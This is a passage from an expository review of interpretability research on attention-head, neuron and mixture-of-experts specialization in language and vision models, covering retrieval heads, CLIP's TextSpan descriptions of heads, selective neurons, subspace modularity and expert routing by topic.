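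That drift weakens the claim that the pruned heads were useless, because the encoder kept learning while heads were removed, and the remaining heads could take over their work. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads without any retraining. They could remove about 20 percent of all heads from a larger English–French model before quality dropped noticeably, and 40 percent from BERT, a text model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining probably explains much of the gap between these percentages and the earlier 38 of 48, though the models differ and the earlier figure counts only encoder heads.

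Removing one head at a time from the English–French model changed the BLEU score significantly for only eight of the 96 encoder heads, and in four of those cases the score went up. At the significance threshold used, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance. But the last layer of attention from the decoder to the English sentence needed several heads, since keeping only its best one lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

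### Retrieval heads

In current language models, the best-studied role belongs to retrieval heads, which copy facts from long inputs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking a question about it. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. As the model writes its answer, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is

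$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. About 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified in each of the models, which came from four families. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's retrieval score below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. Models with their retrieval heads masked still wrote fluently but made up answers. They also became worse at answering questions about recent news articles supplied in the input, but changed little on questions they could answer from memory. Retrieval heads therefore specialize in finding information in the input, and the subject of the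 text seems to matter little.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, confirmed the basic finding in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where 4.1 to 8.5 percent of heads were retrieval heads. In OLMo-2-7B, masking the 87 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates at different speeds, and the slowest pairs remain informative over the longest distances. Bayram found that zeroing the 32 slowest of 128 coordinates in the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random coordinates left it at 0.98.

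Researchers agree less about which heads count as retrieval heads. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of exact copying. Using realistic questions about long texts, they measured how much attention each head directed from the words of a question to the relevant passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Two random lists of 32 from this model's 1,024 heads would share one head on average, so the two methods detect something in common. Masking the new set nearly abolished retrieval of hidden sentences. Masking the old set had far less effect, even though the old set had been found using that test. Bayram also compared two detection methods and found that their lists shared about 64 percent of their heads in OLMo-2 but only about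 36 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

A fixed list also doesn't show how the active heads change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test separately at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads passed at a typical step, but 238 different heads passed at least once. The average overlap between the heads active at one step and a fixed list of the 20 strongest was 0.35, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. With 13 active heads, the overlap could be at most 13/20, or 0.65. Masking each step's active heads did more damage than masking an equal number from the fixed list, but this comparison favors the active heads because the researchers identified them from the same step that they then tested. Wu and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the pattern in a long-context version of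 Llama-2-7B, where 12 heads were active in every test and weaker ones responded only to certain tokens or contexts.

The share of heads with this role depends on how the designers divide the layer into heads. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in whether their long-range layers had many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The totals below count heads in those layers, and the last column gives the average score, from 0 to 100, on 13 long-context tasks.

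| Heads per layer | Width of each head | Retrieval heads | Share | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 7.0 of 96 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 8.3 of 48 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 4 | 512 | 6.3 of 24 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changed, so the models with wider heads devoted more of their attention parameters to retrieval. Task scores varied a good deal between training runs, but larger models with 3 billion parameters showed the same ordering. Another comparison separated the width of the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, from the width of the values, which determine what information it passes on. Models with wide queries and keys but narrow values scored 37.8, while models with the reverse scored 31.3, so finding the right position seems to be the harder part of this task.

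### Local and global heads in vision models

In a vision transformer the tokens are image patches, and the standard measure of where a head looks is attention distance, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced for these models. It is the average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it takes information from, weighted by attention:

$$d_h = \operatorname{mean}_t \sum_i A^h_{t,i}\,\lVert p_t - p_i \rVert$$

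Here $p_t$ and $p_i$ are the locations of the two patches, and the result is averaged over many images. A head that attended equally to every patch of a 224 × 224 pixel image would have an average distance of about 117 pixels. A large distance may therefore mean only that the head averages over the whole image, rather than attending specifically to distant patches.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged this distance over 5,000 images. The lowest layers contained both local and global heads, while the highest contained only global ones. Local and global heads also produced different features. Among groups of first-layer heads, the most local produced features most similar to those in the early layers of a convolutional network, where each unit takes input from only a small neighborhood. The similarity fell steadily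 as the heads became more global.

Models learn this arrangement during training, and it depends on both the data and the task. When Raghu and colleagues trained large models on ImageNet alone, without first using a much larger image collection, the early local heads did not form and the models performed much worse. The researchers suggest that local information is important for good performance, although training on less data could also hurt a model in other ways. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found only global heads in the last layers of models trained with labels or captions, or by two methods that use neither, but models trained to reconstruct images kept heads with a wide range of attention distances in their later layers.

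Local and global heads attend over different distances, but both run at every patch of the image. A local head attends to patches near the one it is updating, wherever that patch is. Both kinds of head therefore cover the whole image, whereas an expert in the weather network specialized in an area of the map.

### What CLIP's heads write

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A head's output can therefore be compared with words. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote the image vector as a sum of contributions from individual layers, heads and patches. To measure how much the sum depended on a contribution, they replaced it with its average over many images. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which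 contain 64 heads in the model they studied most closely.

Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes each head in words as follows:

1. Record the head's contribution for a large set of images.
2. Turn 3,498 short descriptions, which ChatGPT wrote, into vectors with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Compare each description with all the recorded contributions, and pick the one whose similarity scores vary most from image to image.
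4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then pick again.

Without the removal step, the second choice might be a near-synonym of the first. The researchers then read each head's list and labeled the head if the descriptions had something in common. For one head the list began with charcoal gray, sepia tones and a white backdrop, so they labeled it "colors". They gave other heads labels such as shapes, textures, counting and geographic location. Each label refers to a kind of property, and the head's output distinguishes between values of that property, such as Arizona and Seoul for the location head. But the researchers also asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of patterns they had already noticed, which made it easier for those patterns to top a list.

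Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the descriptions captured what the model used. They reduced each of the 64 heads' contributions to the part that 60 descriptions could express, and replaced all other contributions with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25 to 72.77 percent. Using random directions or common single words instead of the descriptions lowered accuracy more. This supports the descriptions as a set, but it does not test whether a one-word label is right for a head.

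A test on the Waterbirds dataset, which combines birds with backgrounds, came closer to checking the location labels. Models tend to misclassify a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. If the labels were right, removing the direct contributions of the heads labelled with locations should make CLIP rely less on the background. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. The random column shows the best of five attempts, each removing ten random heads.

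| CLIP model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

Removing the location heads helped most in all three models. Removing random heads also helped in two of them, so only part of the improvement over the first column is specific to the location heads. In ViT-L-14, that part is about 15 of the 25 points.

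The sum can also be split by patch, which shows which parts of the picture contributed to a head's output. In one image, the patches that moved a location head's output toward the description "Photo taken in Paris, France" showed the Eiffel Tower. The areas that contribute to a head's output depend on the content of each image. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads had no single property. They suggest that some heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may have lacked the right ones, or that some heads make sense only in combination.

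### Overlap between heads

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot switch off even when its role is irrelevant. When models made up answers in Wu and colleagues' tests, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. Heads therefore divide the input by how much weight they give each part of it. At a typical step in Lin and colleagues' test, 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads were copying, and the rest were still adding something to the hidden state. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) uses a simplified model that can be solved mathematically to show that redundant heads can add noise because they cannot switch off, and that an attention rule that lets them do so performs better.

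Several heads often share a role. Voita and colleagues found more than one head for the same grammatical relation. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the weaker ones still recovered part of the hidden sentence, so a model might mention the sandwich in that sentence but omit the park. Other heads may also make up for a missing one.

Heads in the same layer differ from one another. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B and found that most layers contained at least one pair whose outputs pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Such differences are weak evidence of a useful division of labor. In a theoretical model of training, *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) found that heads trained on too little data can differ simply because each has fitted different noise in the sample.

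### Are there heads for single subjects?

Researchers have documented positional and functional heads much better than topical ones, and recent studies of language models still mostly sort heads by operation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles and found heads in the middle layers that gather information within a statement, and heads from the middle layers onward that look up whether a statement is true. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports retrieval heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and mathematics heads in higher layers. The "mathematics" label is ambiguous in the same way as the LaTeX expert's, because a head that matters for calculation may not respond to mathematics as a subject.

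In models that take both images and text, attention heads divide broadly by type of input. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that heads important for visual tasks attended mainly to image tokens and heads important for recalling knowledge attended mainly to text, while some heads attended to both. *V-SEAM* (2025) ranked heads by their effect on questions about color, material and spatial relations. In one of its two models, some of the same heads ranked highly for several kinds of question.

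The closest thing to heads that specialize in a subject appears in *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), which ranked heads by their relevance to a chosen concept. Editing as few as 1 percent of heads could suppress or strengthen that concept in the output of both language and vision-language models. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) selected heads in LLaVA, a vision-language model, for various image datasets and found that datasets with related meanings shared more heads. Three datasets that looked quite different but all contained numerals shared heads, which suggests that those heads help to recognize numbers wherever they appear.

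These results show that some heads matter more than others for a given concept. A head strictly dedicated to one subject would also contribute little to everything else, and the sharing between datasets suggests that many of these heads are not that specialized. Older evidence supports this. When Michel and colleagues repeated their head removals on text from a different domain, the heads that had mattered most usually mattered most again, with a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets of results.

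Even a well-supported label may describe a head's job too broadly. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that help a model tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, and found candidates in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Changing the words' position or part of speech disrupted the smaller model's heads much more than the larger model's. The smaller model's heads may have been doing simpler jobs that happened to help with the original sentences. If the test had used only those sentences, the heads in both models would have received the same label.

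## How neurons in dense networks group by language, topic and task

A dense network has far more neurons than attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons. Nobody can inspect that many neurons by hand, so researchers usually start with a category, such as French text or arithmetic, and search for neurons that respond more strongly to it than to other input.

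### Searching for selective neurons

A typical search has three steps:

1. Run the model on text from several categories and record every neuron's activations.
2. Score each neuron by how much its activity differs between categories, and pick the most selective ones.
3. Switch those neurons off, and compare the damage inside the category with the damage outside it.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this for languages in *Language-Specific Neurons*, using models such as Llama-2 and BLOOM. They measured how often each neuron was active in each language, rescaled those rates into shares $p_\ell$ that sum to one, and computed their entropy:

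$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \ln p_\ell$$

The entropy is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. If a neuron is active on 40 percent of French tokens and 5 percent each of English and Chinese tokens, the languages' shares of the total are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.64. A neuron that was equally active in all three languages would have an entropy of 1.10. A neuron with rates of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 percent would also have an entropy of 0.64, even though it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron to be active often enough in at least one language. They selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy. Most of these were in the first and last layers, and switching off one language's neurons mainly harmed the model's performance in that language.

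Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, divided each feed-forward block into groups of neurons resembling the experts of an MoE model. They found that neurons specialized in the same function tended to fall into the same groups, and that disturbing such a group's activations significantly affected that function. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) review this line of work in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* and note that later studies have found neurons associated with code and mathematics.

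In a search across 459,000 neurons, a fluke that affects one in a thousand will produce 459 apparent specialists. An investigator who ablates them on the same text used to select them may mistake some of these flukes for real specialists, so the test needs text that was not used for selection.

The test also needs a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. When Ji and colleagues switched off 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 94.2 to 63.8 percent, while scores on three other benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. If someone had picked those neurons for their activity on mathematics, the result would have looked like strong evidence that they were mathematics neurons. It is safer to draw several random sets and measure how much their effects vary.

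Some neurons matter for many kinds of task. Ji and colleagues recorded activations on four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They count a channel of any weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 90 of about 1.2 million such neurons brought all four benchmark scores to zero, while switching off 90 random ones changed no score by more than about 2 points. One of the benchmarks is multiple choice, where guessing would score about 25 percent, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. An investigator who selected neurons only for high activity on mathematics could easily include some of these 90. Switching them off would make performance on mathematics collapse, and only tests on other subjects would show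 that performance on the other subjects had collapsed too.

### Four domains of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader test, with 46 tasks and six dense models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Human brains handle language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning in largely separate networks, and the study tested whether a model's neurons divide the same way. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and code. The language tasks covered only English grammar and word meaning, so the study doesn't show whether some neurons specialize in particular languages.

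Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Han and colleagues scored neuron $j$ by

$$\text{attribution}_j = \left(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The derivative is the rate at which that preference changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and a derivative of 0.1, would score 0.15. Another neuron might react just as strongly to the plural, but it would score zero if its activation had no effect on the choice of verb. The score estimates what would happen if the neuron's activation came from the other problem,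 without a separate run of the model for every neuron.

For each task, the researchers listed the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores, considering only neurons with positive scores. Each list had roughly 1,300 to 2,500 neurons, depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains, and the difference was clear in all six models. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

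The average overlap of 12.9 percent between tasks in the same domain means that two lists of equal length share about 23 percent of their members, so most of the top neurons differ even within a domain. The average overlap of 3.0 percent between tasks in different domains is about 60 times what chance would predict, because two random lists, each containing 0.1 percent of the same pool, would overlap by about 0.05 percent.

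Han and colleagues then tested for causal effects. While a model worked on one task, they gave the neurons on another task's list the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative problem. They never tested a list on the task that had produced it. The lists from tasks in other domains were a useful control because, unlike a random set, they contained neurons that mattered for something. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

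| Domain of the altered neurons | Tasks in domain | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average drop was 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. About two-thirds of the within-domain pairs were formal, so the within-domain average mostly reflects arithmetic, logic and code. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker because the difference in the last row was not statistically significant.

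These drops are also larger than those from switching the neurons off. Replacing a neuron's activation with one from the alternative problem pushes the model toward the wrong answer, whereas setting it to zero only removes the neuron's contribution. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activations of formal neurons lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2. That was still much more than the 0.7 points lost outside the domain. But the model kept most of its ability without these neurons, so the lists do not contain everything it needs for formal reasoning.

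The separation also depends on how many of each task's most important neurons are counted. When Han and colleagues included the top 5 percent of neurons, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent between them, so the ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap fell from more than four to 1.4. Altering this many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. The specialized neurons are concentrated among the most important ones for each task, and the much larger population ranked below them is more mixed.

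Tasks in a domain share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap. Social problems mention feelings, for example, and physical ones mention materials. The researchers checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the overlap. Shared formats might still contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples. Format is a less likely explanation for arithmetic, because problems written in digits and in words relied on many of the same neurons.

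### Separate directions in shared neurons

Comparing lists of neurons can miss a division of labor. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations $n_1$ and $n_2$ depend on a signal $a$ for the content of a picture and a signal $b$ for its style:

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b$$

Suppose two neurons have activations $a + b$ and $a - b$, where $a$ measures content and $b$ measures style. Both neurons respond to both signals, so switching off either one would corrupt both. The layer still separates content from style, because a change in content moves the pair of activations along the direction (1, 1), and a change in style moves it along (1, −1), at right angles to the first. An investigator who only switched off single neurons might miss this. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the activations are 4 and 2. Removing everything along (1, 1) subtracts (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1), which removes the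 content and keeps the style intact. This is not superposition, since two signals fit in two dimensions.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, each function has its own neurons, so sorting the neurons into groups separates the functions. At the second level, each function has its own subspace, which is the set of activation patterns that can be made by combining certain directions. These subspaces are at right angles to each other, so a rotation can give each function its own axes, as in the example. The strictest level is a special case of the second in which no rotation is needed.

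At the third level, the subspaces are separate but may be at any angle. Suppose instead that $n_1 = 2a + b$ and $n_2 = a + 2b$. The directions for content and style are now only 37 degrees apart, and no rotation can give each its own axis. A linear map still recovers both signals exactly:

$$a = \frac{2n_1 - n_2}{3}, \qquad b = \frac{2n_2 - n_1}{3}$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the activations are 7 and 5, and the formulas return 3 and 1. Saha and colleagues limit how much the map can stretch some directions relative to others. Without this limit, the map could pull apart directions that were almost identical, which would make even tiny errors in the activations large.

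To test real networks, they learned a matrix $Q$ that turns a layer's output $h$ into three blocks of numbers:

$$Qh = [z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}]$$

For images, they trained $Q$ so that the content block would be similar for the same scene in different artistic styles, and the style block would be similar for different scenes in the same style. Their test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles. For each of the resulting 10,000 images, they found the 99 nearest neighbors in each block and counted how many shared its style. The style ratio is the average count in the style block divided by the average count in the content block, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The content ratio works the same way.

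For language models, one block was for grammar and the other for meaning. The researchers matched each sentence with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same structure but different words. A grammar score of 0.9 means the meaning block yielded only a tenth as many grammatical matches as the grammar block. The table shows results for the image model Swin-Base and a small language model.

| What $Q$ may do | Style ratio | Content ratio | Grammar score | Meaning score |
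|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort units into groups | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotate | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Apply any limited linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Sorting separated almost nothing in the image model and only a little in the language model, whereas a rotation separated both pairs of functions much better. A more flexible map can always fit its training data at least as well as a stricter one, so the results on new images and sentences matter most. Saha and colleagues also ran control experiments and concluded from them that the maps reveal structure already in the networks. The pattern held for several other kinds of image model but not for the ResNet family, where style retrieval was poor at every level. High scores for meaning are less surprising because a paraphrase often reuses words from the original.

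Saha and colleagues describe the vision and language results as ablations in their abstract, but they tested those models only by finding neighbors. The results therefore show that the two kinds of information lie in different directions, but not that later layers use them separately. The researchers ran the ablations on much smaller recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on 11 simple decision and memory tasks. They calculated a separation index by subtracting the larger of the two unintended drops in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones, counting negative results as zero. If removing task A's subspace lowers accuracy by 60 points on A and 10 on B, and removing B's lowers it by 50 on B and 5 on A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

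For two unrelated tasks, networks with one kind of activation function scored 0.59 when the researchers removed groups of units and 0.73 when they removed perpendicular subspaces. Networks with another kind scored 0.00 for units, 0.37 for perpendicular subspaces and 0.47 for subspaces at any angle. Earlier researchers had described this second kind of network as lacking modules, so these results are the best causal evidence that looking only at units can miss modules.

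These findings are compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that separate domains use separate neurons. Grammar and word meaning both fall within Han and colleagues' language domain, so the two could share neurons while arithmetic used others. The studies also examined different units. Han and colleagues ranked feed-forward neurons, while Saha and colleagues, in the language models, sorted coordinates of a late layer's output, averaged over the sentence.

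An auditor using subspaces needs to know in advance which two functions to look for, because training $Q$ requires examples that vary one while holding the other fixed. Neurons are already part of the network and can be examined without choosing functions first, which is one reason it matters how many of them have a single function.

### Are most neurons clean?

The standard view is that many neurons are polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) argued that this makes neurons a poor unit for human understanding. A rater in that study scored neurons from a one-layer language model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still started from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context.

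From preliminary audits of what makes each neuron pole fire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A main job can have small offshoots, and much of the disagreement is about how to count them. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as ordinary growth from one concept to a neighboring one, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well count two unrelated jobs. Even if the growth was orderly, a label based on "iy" would not help an auditor predict that the neuron fires on "do it yourself".

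How specialized a neuron looks also depends on the cutoff for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Similarly, the less important neurons in Han and colleagues' longer lists were less specialized. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's technical companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that neurons in one MoE model had most of their influence when their activations were extreme, roughly the top and bottom 3 percent. Most of those neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this test was easy because the alternative was random text.

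Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1 percent or fewer concerns unrelated concepts in a neuron's output. They identified those concepts with the J-lens, which estimates how a direction in an intermediate layer affects the model's eventual output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages these effects over many positions in text, some of which add a good deal of noise. The figure therefore depends partly on how accurately the J-lens identifies the concepts in a neuron's output.

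Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, the neuron could also promote one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others, but never both at once. Cammarata avoids this problem by counting the positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron that promotes two unrelated concepts can count as two clean poles.

The conflicting figures can therefore all be correct. The older ratings and Cammarata's audits both concern what makes neurons fire, but they differ in the model, the tools and the treatment of weak activations. Some of the apparently unrelated jobs in Cammarata's audits also turned out to share an output, like those of the "John" neuron described earlier. For example, the Titanic neuron often fired where the next word was "boat". The audit tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. No independent study has yet checked the 90 percent figure,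 although inneratom-ai has announced one. The choice of text could also change the figure. testingthewaters (2026) raises this concern in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* because auditors care most about how models behave in unexpected situations.

A model could be hard to explain even if each of its neurons had a clear meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that, for particular tasks, neuron-based explanations can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. Accounting for everything a model does on a token takes far more neurons. inneratom-ai kept the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and measured how many a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest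 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap found a milder version of the problem with single facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

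## Whether experts in language models divide text by topic

Researchers disagree about whether experts divide text by topic. Some report domain experts in every model they test, while others call expert specialization an illusion or a myth. A router's choices are exact and easy to record, but researchers differ in how they analyze them, mostly in which tokens they count and what they compare the counts with.

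### Three early models

Three 2024 papers on open MoE models reported different patterns. Jiang and colleagues found almost no division by topic in Mistral AI's Mixtral. Xue and colleagues found that the router in OpenMoE chose experts mostly by token identity, sending a given token to much the same experts whatever text surrounded it. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues found experts that specialized strongly in certain kinds of document.

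They defined the domain specialization of expert $i$ for a domain $D$ as

$$\frac{N^{(k)}_{i,D}}{N_D}$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from the domain and $N^{(k)}_{i,D}$ is the number of those for which expert $i$ is among the router's top $k$ choices. This is the selection rate under another name. OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts per token, so choosing at random would give every expert a rate of 12.5 percent. For one expert in the first layer, the rate on scientific papers from arXiv was close to 100 percent. Many other experts ran well above or below chance on arXiv papers or on code from GitHub. On C4, a general crawl of the web, the rates were much closer to 12.5 percent.

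Muennighoff and colleagues also counted how often Mixtral used each expert. Mixtral runs two of its eight experts on each token, so random selection would use each one 25 percent of the time. Its experts stayed close to that figure in every domain. The researchers suspect this is because the experts all started from the same dense model, which may have limited how far they could diverge.

As in the earlier medical example, an expert with a high selection rate for arXiv text can still process mostly other text. ArXiv papers supplied only about 0.5 percent of OLMoE's training tokens. If an expert with an average load processed all of them, they would make up about 4 percent of its tokens. If it also processed all the other scientific papers in the data, scientific papers would make up about 15 percent.

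### Topic or vocabulary

Subjects differ in their vocabulary, so an expert that responds only to certain words can look like a subject specialist. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore also measured vocabulary specialization, the share of a token's occurrences that go to a given expert:

$$\frac{N^{(k)}_{x,i}}{N_x}$$

Here $N_x$ is the number of times the token $x$ occurs, and $N^{(k)}_{x,i}$ is the number of times it goes to expert $i$. The results below use only the router's first choice, so chance is one in 64, or 1.6 percent. All the experts are in layer 7.

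| Expert | Apparent theme | Share of each word's occurrences sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Family | brother 91%, daughter 78%, father 72% |
| 7 | Religion | Jesus 98%, pray 81%, Holy 80% |
| 43 | Places | Iraq 95%, Lebanon 90%, Egypt 86% |
| 4 | Measurement | sq 89%, YR 63%, median 41% |

These percentages are far above chance, but the researchers chose the highest-scoring words for each expert, and some words appeared as few as ten times. The lists also include some entries that don't fit the topic, such as the word fragment "inde", which always went to the religion expert.

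The two kinds of specialization were closely linked. The family expert was among the three most active experts in its layer on books, where family words are common. The measurement expert was active on both arXiv and GitHub, probably because papers and code both contain many units and quantities. Suppose an expert is selected for 80 percent of family words and 10 percent of other words, in any kind of text. If family words make up 5 percent of a novel and do not occur in a physics paper, the expert will be selected for 13.5 percent of the words in the novel and 10 percent of those in the paper. A researcher who counted only by document would find that the expert is selected more often for fiction, even though its selection depends only on the words.

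Word identity alone probably cannot explain the most extreme case. If an expert takes nearly every token in arXiv papers, it must take common words such as "the" and "of" along with the technical terms. Those words are also common on the web, where the same layer spreads tokens much more evenly across experts. The router must therefore also use context, which reaches it through the attention step earlier in the layer.

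A more direct test is to keep the words and change the context. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, by Xi Wang, Soufiane Hayou and Eric Nalisnick (2026), reports such a test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, using the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. A sentence of six word pieces, placed in everyday and medical contexts, gave a similar result. These are only two examples, but they conflict with the pattern in OpenMoE, which the researchers attribute to insufficient training.

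### The same experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Yan Wang, Yitao Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the OLMoE developers. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they averaged the weight that the router gave each expert, then listed the top experts. The lists for different domains had an average overlap of about 0.87 in all three models, again measured as shared members divided by all members. OLMoE's lists of eight therefore had about 7.5 experts in common, whereas two random lists would share one.

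Within each layer the researchers identified a "standing committee" of experts. An expert qualified if it made the top list in more than 80 percent of the domains and no other such expert had both a better average rank and a steadier one. Committees had two to five members in the layers the researchers highlight, and just one in many other layers. The committee with the largest share of routing weight was a group of four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which received 70.5 percent. Four of 64 experts would get 6.25 percent if the router spread its weight evenly over the whole layer. But this model picks six experts per token, and four experts that it always picked would get 66.7 percent if the six shared the weight equally. The 70.5 percent share is therefore good evidence that the router kept choosing the same four experts, but very weak evidence that it weighted them more heavily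 than the other two.

The conflict with the earlier OLMoE results probably arises largely because the studies measured different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues counted every token in papers, code and web pages, while Yan Wang and colleagues generally read the router's output only at the last token of each question. At that point in a multiple-choice test, the model is about to name an option, and prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject. An expert that helps produce the answer letter would appear in all nine domains, even if other experts had divided the preceding text by subject.

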